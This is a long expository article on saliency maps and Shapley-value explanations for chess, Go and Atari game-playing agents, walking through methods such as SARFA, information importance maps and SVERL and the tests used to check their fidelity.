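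The Go example comes from MiniGo, an open-source Go program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Four white stones threaten three black stones in the top left corner, and Black answers by starting to surround the white ones. Greydanus and colleagues' score marked nearly every stone on the board, while Iyer and colleagues' marked only a few. SARFA marked the four white stones and the black stones nearby that could help capture them. Puri and colleagues judged this map by eye. Removing a stone can also split a connected group in two or give its neighbours room to escape, so a stone's score includes the effects of any new fight that removing it creates.

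SARFA was also tried on Greydanus and colleagues' Atari agents. If those agents' logits replace Q-values, an action's share is its probability, which avoids the blur method's problem with shifts common to all logits. SARFA's maps of Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders highlight smaller areas than the blur method's, which makes them easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

### Three experts and 100 puzzles

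To compare saliency methods without relying on their own judgment, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200, about national master level, marked the pieces that mattered for each move, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it. The resulting *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020) is public.

Puri and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each method's scores agreed with the experts' markings. This is the probability that a piece the experts marked scores higher than one they didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SARFA reached 0.92, higher than either older method.

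They also tested other ways of combining Δp and K, and the harmonic mean did best. The three removals from Q = (2, 1, 0) show why some of the alternatives had to do worse:

| Score | Piece helping every move | Piece supporting the chosen move | Piece holding back a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δp alone | 0 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| K alone | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
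| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

K alone gives the highest score to a piece whose removal changes nothing, and the average gives such a piece 0.50, more than it gives the piece holding back a rival. The case for the harmonic mean over the geometric mean is much weaker. In this example, the geometric mean separates the second and third pieces slightly better. Puri and colleagues compared all the combinations on the same 100 puzzles they used to rank SARFA against the older methods, so a small lead might not hold on new positions.

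To test SARFA's robustness, "Explain Your Move" removed one random piece that the experts had left unmarked from each puzzle and recomputed the saliency maps. The area under the curve stayed at 0.92, both in this test and in another that removed a piece SARFA had left unmarked. Irrelevant pieces therefore don't easily disrupt the method, at least on average and in positions with one decisive tactic.

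The 0.92 is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how often the three experts agreed with one another. More fundamentally, as Huber and colleagues point out, the test measures whether a map matches human reasoning, not whether it is faithful to the agent's. If an engine found the right move for an unusual reason, an accurate map would score lower. Puri and colleagues also gave puzzles to 40 chess players to see whether the maps helped them find the move.

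### Adapting the method to chess

SARFA treats a chessboard much like an Atari screen, as a set of features to remove one at a time. *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (Fritz and Fürnkranz, 2021) proposes changes that make the method better suited to chess.

SARFA's most obvious gap is that it can't score the king, because a board without a king is illegal. The king stays blank on the map even when it is the target of a checkmating attack. The thesis *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* avoids this problem by moving pieces as well as removing them. It adapts LIME, which alters an input in many ways and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. On 102 puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as existing ones, and it could score the king.

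Another gap is that a SARFA map explains only the first move of a tactic, which takes several. *PVCFA* (Molinari, 2023) scores pieces along a whole line of play. The project's page has results for the puzzles used to test SARFA. There, Molinari argues that a map of the whole line carries more information, because it shows how pieces take part in the entire action, and takes less computation.

*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) still uses plain removal, defining a piece's value as the change in Stockfish 17's evaluation when the piece is removed. The team computed about 24 million such values from grandmaster games, then trained a network to predict them without running the engine. Like Iyer and colleagues' score, these values describe a piece's worth to the position and don't explain a particular move.

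About 1% of the values couldn't be computed, partly because the engine sometimes behaved inconsistently and partly because some removals produce illegal positions. In one example, a piece on g6 shields Black's king on h7 from a white piece on e4. Removing it would leave Black in check with White to move, which is illegal. The same problem arises with any piece that shields the king of the side waiting to move, which chess players call a pinned piece. Pins are among the most common reasons a tactic works, so a removal map leaves out some of the pieces a player would most want to see.

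### A different position

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, object to the whole approach. A perturbation is supposed to be a small change, so that the new output helps explain the original input. In chess, two boards that look almost the same can be completely different positions, and removing a single piece usually changes the nature of the game. The engine then solves a new problem, so the difference between its two answers doesn't measure the missing piece's contribution.

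In about 1.6% of Tang and colleagues' removals, the evaluation changed by more than five times the piece's standard value, which gives a rough idea of how often removal goes badly wrong. When removing one pawn shifts the evaluation by more than five pawns, the pawn was probably blocking something decisive, and the change reflects what happens once that block is gone. SARFA's softmax cancels any effect that is the same for all moves, such as the lost material, but not a new threat that favours one move over another.

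Removing pieces is still useful despite this objection. Chess players ask themselves "What if that knight weren't there?", and Hammersborg and Strümke agree that this way of thinking helps in both playing and evaluating. But the answer describes a difference between two positions, which is a weaker claim than saying what the engine relied on in the original position.

They also tried Grad-CAM on Leela's networks. The maps highlighted important pieces and squares but left large parts of the board blank, and they thought it safe to assume that the pieces there still affected the network's output.

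### A network that receives only part of the board

Their remedy is to control what the network can see during training. A chess network of this type receives the pieces as 12 grids of 8 × 8 squares, one for each type and colour of piece, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands. That makes 768 entries. The method adds a module that decides which entries get through:

1. Run a trained Leela network on positions from a large set of games, and record its probability for every move.
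2. Set up a new network with a masking module in front of it. The module reads the whole board and gives each of the 768 entries a probability P of getting through.
3. For each entry, draw a random number X between 0 and 1. If P is larger than X, the entry passes; otherwise the mask hides it. With P = 0.8, an entry passes four times in five.
4. Give the new network only what has passed, and train it to reproduce the Leela network's move probabilities.
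5. Train the module at the same time, and add a penalty proportional to the sum of all the P values, so that it learns to hide whatever the new network can do without.

Step 3 is a hard yes-or-no decision, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Hammersborg and Strümke used the straight-through estimator, a standard workaround that substitutes an approximate gradient in the backward pass.

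The final values of P form the saliency map, called an information importance map, or II-map. An occupied square shows the value for the piece on it. An empty square shows the highest value among the 12 possible pieces, so this map can mark empty squares, unlike a removal map. But if the mask hides an entry by setting it to zero, as binary masks normally do, the new network receives the same zero from an empty square whether or not the module hides it. A bright empty square would then show what the module would let through, not information that affected the move.

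Hammersborg and Strümke examined the maps on chess puzzles and on positions from famous games, including Garry Kasparov's first game against IBM's Deep Blue. Most maps captured the main threats, but in a mate-in-one puzzle, the king about to be mated got a low value. They suspected that the network didn't need the king as an input because the king stood in a corner next to a rook, where kings very often stand after castling. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its value went up.

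As that example shows, a low value on the map means that the network can do without seeing the piece, perhaps because it can infer where the piece is. The piece may still be the reason for the move. In another puzzle, the module almost completely hid the bishop that had to make the winning move, nothing else on the board revealed where the bishop was, and the network apparently missed the solution.

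### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

Hammersborg and Strümke describe the method as guaranteed to highlight all the information the network uses, and only that information. The claim about "all" is strict, because the new network can't read the entry for a piece the module hides, whereas a dark area on a gradient or attention map gives no such assurance. But P is a probability, so only a value of zero rules a piece out completely, and a piece with P = 0.1 still gets through one time in ten. The claim about "only" is looser, since the network may ignore some of what it receives.

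The guarantee also applies only to the new network. The original Leela network takes the whole board as input, and a copy trained to imitate its moves from partial information may compute them differently. An II-map therefore can't show which pieces the original relied on. Hammersborg and Strümke give no figures for how often the copy chooses the same move or how well it plays.

Hidden pieces may still influence the copy. The module receives the whole board, so its choice of which pieces to show can carry information about the ones it hides. For example, it could show a certain pawn only when a hidden bishop is on the board, and the copy could learn to treat the pawn as a sign of the bishop. The map would then credit the pawn instead of the bishop. Hammersborg and Strümke don't describe this case, but they do say that the training seems to produce "somewhat adversarial representations" and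 may obscure information more than it removes it. They argue that ordinary networks probably learn equally strange representations, and that being able to see them is an advantage.

The main drawback is having to train a second chess network. Hammersborg and Strümke cite an estimate that a network needs about 12 million games to learn to predict human moves acceptably well. Copying a trained network should take fewer, because its output rates every legal move in a position, while a recorded game shows only the move that was played. Training was also very unstable for many combinations of network and module, and Hammersborg and Strümke had to use a smaller module and a lower learning rate. The method also requires choosing the weight of the penalty. A heavier penalty hides more of the board and makes the map sparser, but usually makes the copy worse at predicting the original network's moves.

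## Dividing credit among features with Shapley values

Removing pieces one at a time counts some credit twice when the pieces depend on each other. In an invented position, an engine gives White these chances of winning (with a draw counted as half a win), depending on which of two white pieces, N and P, are on the board:

| Pieces besides the kings | White's winning chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
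| N | 0.6 |
| P | 0.5 |
| N and P | 0.9 |

Removing N from the full board lowers White's chance of winning by 0.4, and removing P lowers it by 0.3. These drops total 0.7, although the two pieces together raise the chance by only 0.4. N alone raises it by 0.1, and P alone doesn't change it. The other 0.3 appears only when both pieces are present, so each drop includes all of it.

To find the Shapley values, add the pieces one at a time, credit each with the change it makes when it arrives, and average over every possible order:

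- If N comes first, N gets 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and P gets 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.
- If P comes first, P gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and N gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

The averages are 0.25 for N and 0.15 for P, which add up to the true change of 0.4. For n features, the value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. The characteristic function, v(S), is the output when only the features in S are present or known. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

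Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, restate the classic result that only this division has four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set get equal credit.
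- **Nullity:** a feature that never makes a difference gets no credit.
- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two other functions, the credits are the same weighted sum.

In a parliament of 100 members with parties of 49, 49 and 2, any two parties form a majority, so each party has a Shapley value of 1/3. Shapley values also help with features that can replace each other, such as two equally close pellets that each score zero when removed alone. Each pellet has a Shapley value of half what one pellet is worth.

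The four properties guarantee that v is divided consistently, but not that v describes the agent well. Researchers still have to decide what the output should be when features are missing, and they need this output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features.

### Sharing a chess evaluation among the pieces

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, divides an engine's evaluation of a whole position among the pieces, whereas SARFA scores pieces for one move. SHAP is a popular software package for estimating Shapley values. Spinnato first converts the engine's score s, in centipawns, to a winning chance for White:

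p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 s))

The conversion keeps every score between 0 and 1, so forced mates, which engines represent by arbitrarily large scores, don't dominate the averages. It also shrinks the differences between large advantages. The first pawn of advantage raises White's chance from 0.50 to 0.59, but the tenth raises it only from 0.965 to 0.975.

Tang and colleagues found signs of a similar effect when they removed single pieces and evaluated the positions with Stockfish 17. Relative to a pawn, the typical values were 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and 5.14 for a queen. Chess books usually give a rook about 5 and a queen about 9. They suspect the low values arise because Stockfish's scores have been tied to the probabilities of a win, draw or loss since version 15.1.

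Spinnato's method keeps both kings on every board, so the starting point is two bare kings, a certain draw worth 0.5. Removing another piece, such as a pinned one, can make the position illegal. The program then switches the side to move, and if the position is still illegal, it scores it as a draw. Both fixes can distort the values. After a switch, the missing piece's credit includes the value of having the move. And if White's chance is 0.95 with a piece and the board without it is scored as a 0.5 draw, the piece gets 0.45 of credit on that board regardless of its role there.

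Spinnato's simplest example has two white rooks against a black queen, with White to move, and can be checked by hand. The engine's winning chances for White are:

| White's rooks | With the black queen | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| e4 only | 0.277 | 0.983 |
| e3 only | 0.283 | 0.980 |
| Neither | 0.017 | 0.500 |

For the rook on e4, the formula gives

(0.983 − 0.500)/3 + (0.997 − 0.980)/6 + (0.277 − 0.017)/6 + (0.500 − 0.283)/3 = 0.28

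The other rook also gets 0.28 and the queen gets −0.56, so the three values sum to zero, as they should in an even position. But more than half of the rook's 0.28 comes from the first term, the effect of adding a rook to bare kings, which has little to do with the rook's value when two rooks face a queen.

The formula gives each set size the same total weight. With 14 pieces, the effect of removing one piece from the real board therefore gets only 1/14 of the weight in that piece's value, and the other 13/14 goes to boards with more pieces missing. Spinnato warns that a piece's value isn't the change that removing it would cause.

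### What the piece values showed

In one endgame, each side has a rook and four pawns. Black's rook on b5 is hemmed in by pawns and contributes 0.32 to Black's side, while White's rook on b2 is freer and contributes 0.56 to White's. Spinnato attributes the difference to mobility. In two other endgames, a white bishop faces a black knight. In one, the bishop gets more credit (0.36 to 0.26) on an open board where it can switch quickly between wings. In the other, White's own pawns block the bishop, and the knight gets more credit (0.40 to 0.27).

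These results agree with what chess players are taught, but efficiency explains part of them. White's winning chance in the rook endgame is 0.975, so White's pieces must receive 0.475 more credit in total than Black's. The gap of 0.24 between the rooks is about half of that. In the bishop and knight endgames, the winning side's piece also gets more credit. Averaging also reduces the trap's effect on the credit of Black's rook, because each pawn around the rook is missing from the board when the rook is added in half of all orders.

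Spinnato also compared Stockfish with Leela on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish gave White a winning chance of 0.906, and Leela gave 0.671. They disagreed most about White's rook on f6 and Black's queen on h8. With Stockfish, the rook counted for 0.41 and the queen for 0.30; with Leela, each counted for 0.35. Comparing the engines piece by piece locates their disagreement more precisely than comparing their overall scores. However, these differences are only 0.05 or 0.06 and are estimated from a sample of boards. The two engines' centipawns may also not mean the same thing, in which case converting them to winning chances would produce some of the disagreement.

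Sampling is necessary because the number of altered boards doubles with each piece. Fourteen pieces besides the kings allow 16,384 boards, and the 30 at the start of a game allow about a billion. Spinnato evaluates at most 10,000 altered boards per position, giving Stockfish 0.1 seconds for each and 5 seconds for the real position. The practical limit is about 14 pieces besides the kings, and a position of that size takes roughly five minutes on a laptop. The method therefore suits endgames and simple puzzles better than crowded middlegames.

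As with SARFA, the kings never get a value. In a 2015 game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move, which these values can't highlight. Spinnato proposes the method mainly as a teaching aid but hasn't tested it with learners.

### Groups of stones in a Go network

A Shapley value hides which pieces work together. In the opening example, N's 0.25 consists of 0.1 that N earns alone and half of the 0.3 that N and P earn as a pair. The effect that belongs to a set S as a whole, after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets, is its interaction:

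I(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

For N and P, this gives 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.3. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, extracted interactions from the value network of KataGo, an open-source Go program that has beaten top human players. They hoped to find shapes that people could learn from. Their v is the logarithm of White's odds of winning, so adding 1 to v would raise White's chance of winning an even game from 50% to 73%. They added OR interactions, which take effect when at least one stone in a set is present, to the AND interactions defined above, which take effect only when all the stones are present.

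Each analysis covered ten stones, five of each colour, and treated the rest of the board as fixed background, which limited the number of boards to 1,024 per position. At first, most of the important interactions involved many stones, so they looked like memorized positions rather than reusable shapes. Zhou and colleagues traced this to boards where one colour far outnumbers the other. Real games have about equal numbers of white and black stones, and the network's score levels off when the imbalance is large. They subtracted a correction for the imbalance and, optionally, penalized interactions among six or more stones.

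With the correction, more than 90% of the interactions had only small effects. This is partly because the fitting procedure searches for the split between AND and OR interactions that gives the smallest total effect, and can also adjust each board's score slightly. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses a few simple patterns.

A position still had about 100 to 250 notable interactions, too many to teach. Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of stones that recur in several interactions, and gave each group T a score:

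φ(T) = Σ_S (|T| / |S|) × I(S), summed over every set S that contains T

Professional players guided the choice of 50 groups of stones, and many of the scores made sense to them. In one game, adding one white stone to a group lowered the group's score for White, and the players agreed that the stone was a low-value move.

Other results puzzled them. One group of three stones scored +1.00, which favours White, but replacing one of the three gave −1.15, which favours Black. In another game, two groups of four that shared three stones scored +1.34 and −1.71. Zhou and colleagues present such conflicts as possible new insights into Go. The conflicts could also be artefacts of the correction, or of running KataGo on boards with stones missing, which may never have appeared in its training. If the scores reflect how KataGo evaluates these shapes, the shapes should have similar effects in other games,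 which players could check. The cases that made sense aren't independent support either, because the players were among the paper's authors and interpreted the scores after seeing them.

### Missing features in an agent's state

An engine can evaluate a board without a knight, but an agent's policy isn't defined for a state in which some features are unknown. SHAP usually fills the gaps with values from other states, as if all features were independent, and can produce combinations that never occur. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, average over real states instead:

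π_C(a|s) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s_C) π(a|s′)

Here s_C stands for the known features of state s, and p(s′|s_C) is how often the agent is in state s′ when it observes those features. The policy only receives states that the agent visits, which avoids off-manifold inputs.

Researchers had already applied Shapley values to policies and value functions, often without making clear what they were explaining. Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), has three separate targets, each with its own characteristic function:

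- **Behaviour:** the probability of an action, using π_C.
- **Outcomes:** the return the agent would actually receive if it followed π_C whenever it was in state s and its normal policy everywhere else.
- **Predictions:** the average value estimate over states that match the known features.

Shapley values of a policy explain the first target, and those of a value function explain the third. Neither explains performance, because neither measures how the return would change if the agent had to act without a feature.

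### Three explanations of two turns

An example from the 2025 paper shows how the three differ. A car passes two junctions, each with a sign giving the direction and distance to its destination. The first sign is "right, 10 miles" and the second is "left, 2 miles", and the car turns as directed. Each turn subtracts 1 point and reaching the destination adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, a left turn would lead to an equally short route. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip with −1.

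The car is at each junction equally often, and either feature alone is enough to identify the junction. Direction and distance therefore get equal credit throughout.

| Target | First junction: known → unknown | Credit for each feature | Second junction: known → unknown | Credit for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 1 → 0.5 | +0.25 | 1 → 0.5 | +0.25 |
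| Outcome (actual return) | 8 → 8 | 0 | 9 → 4 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | 8 → 8.5 | −0.25 | 9 → 8.5 | +0.25 |

The 4 is the car's average return from turning at random at the second junction, where it gets either 9 or −1. The 8.5 is the average of the two value estimates. At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the return. It lowers the predicted return because it shows that the destination is still far away, so the −0.25 doesn't mean that the sign harms the agent.

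The contrast is sharper in Tic-Tac-Toe, where perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so the value function is zero everywhere. In one position, the agent has to block the opponent from completing a line. The Shapley values of the value function are zero for all nine squares, while the outcome values are highest for the opponent's two marked squares. This is a strong argument against using V(s) to explain a move. It is a weaker argument against using the gap between two moves' Q-values, because the gap between the block and any other move would be large here, since every other move loses.

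### Information a feature carries, and information the agent uses

Averaging over visited states can credit a feature that the agent ignores. Suppose the car's program reads only the direction and turns at random if the direction is hidden. Beechey and colleagues calculate that direction would then get 0.5 of the credit for the first turn and distance nothing. But averaging over visited states gives each 0.25, because the distance also identifies the junction.

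The same problem would arise in Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball. Each object's position can be roughly predicted from the other's, so both would get credit whichever one the agent relied on, and the map would look much the same in either case. SHAP's method of filling gaps independently gives no credit to an unused feature, but it would feed the network unrealistic screens, with the ball at the top and the paddle at the bottom. Beechey and colleagues prefer real states, and argue that neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree anyway.

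It is also easy to explain Shapley values in a way that sounds plausible but is wrong. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues applied SVERL to a taxi that has to collect a passenger. They reported that the taxi's y-coordinate mattered more to performance than its x-coordinate, and gave a plausible reason. The 2025 paper corrects this. They had accidentally swapped the two values, and their reason covered only some of the feature combinations.

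Beechey and colleagues handled a later example more carefully. In a small game of Minesweeper, some unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome values, possibly because seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They computed the behaviour values for opening those squares, which were positive, as this explanation requires.

SVERL can also score features over a whole task by hiding them in every state instead of one. *BXRL* (2026) extends this version by replacing expected return with any measure of behaviour that can be computed for a policy.

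### How far the method scales

The Minesweeper game is about as large as exact calculation allows. It has a 4 × 4 board, two mines, 16 features and around 175,000 states. The highest behaviour and outcome values went to the one square whose number was enough to locate the second mine, which seems right.

For larger problems, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks. The first receives a state with some features replaced by a marker and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Because it can't know the hidden features, its best prediction is the average over matching states, which is π_C. The second network learns to output all the Shapley values at once. For randomly chosen sets C, training reduces

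[v(C) − v(none) − Σ φ_i over the features in C]²

They tested the method on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, where the exact answers are known, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, so a typical error was under 0.1. The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Both networks settled after roughly a million updates each, about as many as in the versions with 24 or 30 features.

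However, nobody can calculate the correct values for the large versions. The second network's low error shows only that it agrees with the first, and both could be wrong. The values look sensible in the one large example presented, where recent guesses and their clues get most of the credit and empty rows get almost none.

A chessboard has 64 squares, a Go board has 361 points, and a standard Atari input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values. The number of features may not be the main obstacle, since it had little effect on how much training was needed in a test on simple grids. A harder problem is estimating which states match a partial observation. Half the pixels of an Atari frame may match only one frame in the agent's memory, leaving nothing to average over. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that stored experience covers large state spaces only sparsely, and suggest learning a model of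 the states instead. A study of Connect Four trained the agent with some features hidden, but Beechey and colleagues object that the study limited how many could be hidden at once.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applies Shapley values to Atari agents in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner after reducing the number of features. A convolutional network compresses four frames to 16 numbers, and the Shapley values divide credit for the agent's decision among those numbers. They may show that feature 13 matters most, but they do not show what feature 13 represents on the screen, so the result is not a saliency map. Qian and colleagues leave interpreting the features to future work. The A2C agents in both games also took the same action throughout, so there was no choice to explain.

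Grouping pixels into objects would make the features easier to understand. Beechey and colleagues suggested a form of grouping in 2023 for inputs with thousands of features. Pong's ball and two paddles would have only eight combinations, few enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. Researchers would still have to define what the agent receives as input when the ball is unknown. Erasing the ball would not represent this, because a screen without a ball is a normal game situation, as in Breakout.

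## Measuring whether a map reflects the network

Beechey and colleagues could check their Shapley values on small games because they could calculate the exact answers. For a saliency map of an Atari agent, researchers have to test fidelity indirectly. They alter parts of the frame in order of saliency, scramble the network's weights, or choose a task where the rules of the game determine which pieces matter. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that systematic measurement of this kind is still scarce for game-playing agents.

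### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest saliency score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few with a neutral fill, such as black.
3. Run the network on the altered frame and record the output that the map explains.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left of the frame, and plot the output against the share of pixels replaced.

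The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and its score is the area under the curve of the network's output. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which covers explanation methods for vision models, notes that a low area is better, because the output drops early if the map is accurate and the pixels that matter most are removed first. The insertion test starts from a blank frame and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high area is better.

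In an invented Pong frame, the ball contributes 0.7 to a Q-value of 1, the paddle 0.2, the score display 0.1 and the background nothing. If a map ranks them in that order, deleting them one by one lowers the Q-value from 1 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the area under the deletion curve is 0.225. The reverse ranking gives 1, 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, an area of 0.775. Insertion would add no information here, since the first map's insertion area is just 1 − 0.225 = 0.775. The two tests give different information when features can replace each other. If either of two pellets is enough to justify a move, the output falls during deletion only after both are gone, but recovers during insertion as soon as one is back.

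*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) adapts both tests to agents. It replaces the removed pixels with a reference value r, chosen for each environment. The altered frame is s × m + r × (1 − m), where s is the original frame and m is 1 for the pixels that remain and 0 for the rest. The paper then records the agent's policy on the altered frame.

A good score shows that changing the marked pixels in this way affects the output more than changing others does. A bad score may mean that the map is wrong, or that the fill produced a frame on which the output means little. The scores also have no natural scale, so they need a baseline, ideally the score of a map of random numbers. Despite these problems, the tests remain standard. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses both tests to compare maps of a model that answers questions about images.

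### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They kept the image fixed and replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and made a new map after each layer. Once all the learned weights are gone, a map that depends on them should look completely different. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact.

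They measured the change by comparing how the two maps rank the pixels (Spearman correlation), how similar the maps are in structure (SSIM), and how well their edges match (correlation of histograms of gradients, or HOGs). The networks included Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller ones that recognized digits and clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when layers of the network were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In its map of a photographed bird, the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once, but the outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself, so someone judging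 the map by eye might think it still explained the network.

The same team compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. They used a network with a single convolutional layer to explain the resemblance. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Inside a uniform area, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too, and only the edges stand out. This is a particular problem in Atari games. On Pong's plain background, the ball and paddles are the most obvious edges, so a map could mark all the right objects without depending on anything the agent had learned.

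In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. The network could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. An agent has no labels to shuffle, so only the weight test applies directly to games.

Failing the weight test is strong evidence against a method, because a map that ignores the weights can't show what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor, since a map of random numbers generated afresh each time would also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends partly on how the random weights are drawn.

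### Five perturbation methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues ran both kinds of test on game-playing agents. The published version of their benchmark (2022) covers DQNs for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They chose these games because DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two badly. They tested 1,000 states from each game with five methods:

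- **Occlusion sensitivity** covers one small square at a time and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls.
- **Noise sensitivity** is their name for Greydanus and colleagues' blur method.
- **SARFA** uses Puri and colleagues' formula, here with small black circles in place of removed chess pieces.
- **RISE** hides random parts of the frame many times over. A pixel's score is the average Q-value, weighted by how visible the pixel was each time.
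- **LIME** divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of patches, and fits a linear model that predicts the Q-value from the patches that remain. The model's weights are the scores. Huber and colleagues tried three ways of drawing the patches.

Each method has settings, such as the size of the square, and researchers often adjust them until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues warn that this can produce convincing maps that don't match the agent's reasoning. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find those that did best on the insertion test, using ten varied states and allowing about three seconds per map. This gives every method a fair chance, but they later ranked the methods on the same test they had used to tune them.

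In the weight test, occlusion sensitivity, SARFA and RISE depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods do in image classifiers. Noise sensitivity did worse because it scores all the actions together. LIME passed on two of the three similarity measures but failed on the one that compares edges. This failure may be due to the measure, because LIME draws its patches from the frame and not from the network, so their borders stay the same whatever the weights are.

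The fidelity test used only insertion, because deleting pixels is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. Each step restored 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the frame. One version of the test started from a black frame and another from random noise, and both recorded two outputs. The first was the chosen action's Q-value divided by its value on the real frame, which mostly reflects how good the situation looks. The second was the advantage, here defined as the chosen action's Q-value minus the average over all actions, which reflects why the agent prefers that action. The table gives the scores for the black starting frame, with the Q-value first and the advantage second.

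| Method | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black) | 3.08 / 1.23 | 3.16 / 0.02 | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.01 / 0.28 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.66 / 0.15 | 3.04 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| SARFA (black) | 0.83 / 1.70 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| RISE | 1.01 / 0.21 | 3.39 / 0.29 | 2.40 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.21 |
| LIME (SLIC patches) | 2.47 / 0.67 | 6.12 / 0.71 | 3.25 / 0.26 | 1.11 / 0.29 |
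| Random map | 0.53 / 0.06 | 2.13 / 0.07 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.56 / 0.13 |

SARFA was best at explaining the choice of action in three of the four games, and occlusion was best or nearly best at explaining the Q-value in the same three. In Breakout, LIME was best at both. The difference is visible in Ms. Pac-Man, where the other methods' maps often marked the score display but none of the SARFA maps that the team looked at did. The score is a good clue to how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

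The ranking did not hold when the starting frame was random noise. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps explained the advantage better than any of the methods did. Part of the cause was a mismatch between the fill used to make the map and the fill used to test it, as with the black and grey squares in Ms. Pac-Man. When SARFA used blurred circles instead of black ones, its advantage score on the noise test rose from −0.74 to 1.12 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 0.20 to 0.73 in Frostbite, while its score on the black test dropped in both games. RISE came closest to working in every condition, but it did much worse than occlusion or SARFA with a suitable fill.

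### Why an altered frame can reward the wrong map

Many of the Q-value scores in the table are above 1, which should be impossible if restoring pixels only brought the agent's estimate back to normal. A score of 3.08 means the network rated the partly restored frames about three times as high, on average, as the real ones. In Breakout, even random maps averaged 2.13. A few states with small Q-values probably account for much of this, because dividing by a small number inflates the result. But Huber and colleagues also report that their agents sometimes valued a completely hidden screen more than the real one. Such overestimates raise a map's score on the insertion test.

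Frames that are half black or full of noise are unlike the frames the network was trained on. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that such inputs make deletion and insertion scores unreliable for image classifiers, often ranking poor maps above better ones.

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) describes a method that searches directly for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier's answer at "bird" while noise replaces everything else. The method easily beat its competitors on tests of this kind, but it did so by creating evidence for the answer. The pixels it kept formed the outline of a new bird's head that wasn't in the photograph. It could draw the head with black background pixels because they stand out against noise, though they are unremarkable in the original image. If the fill had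 been black too, the head would have vanished.

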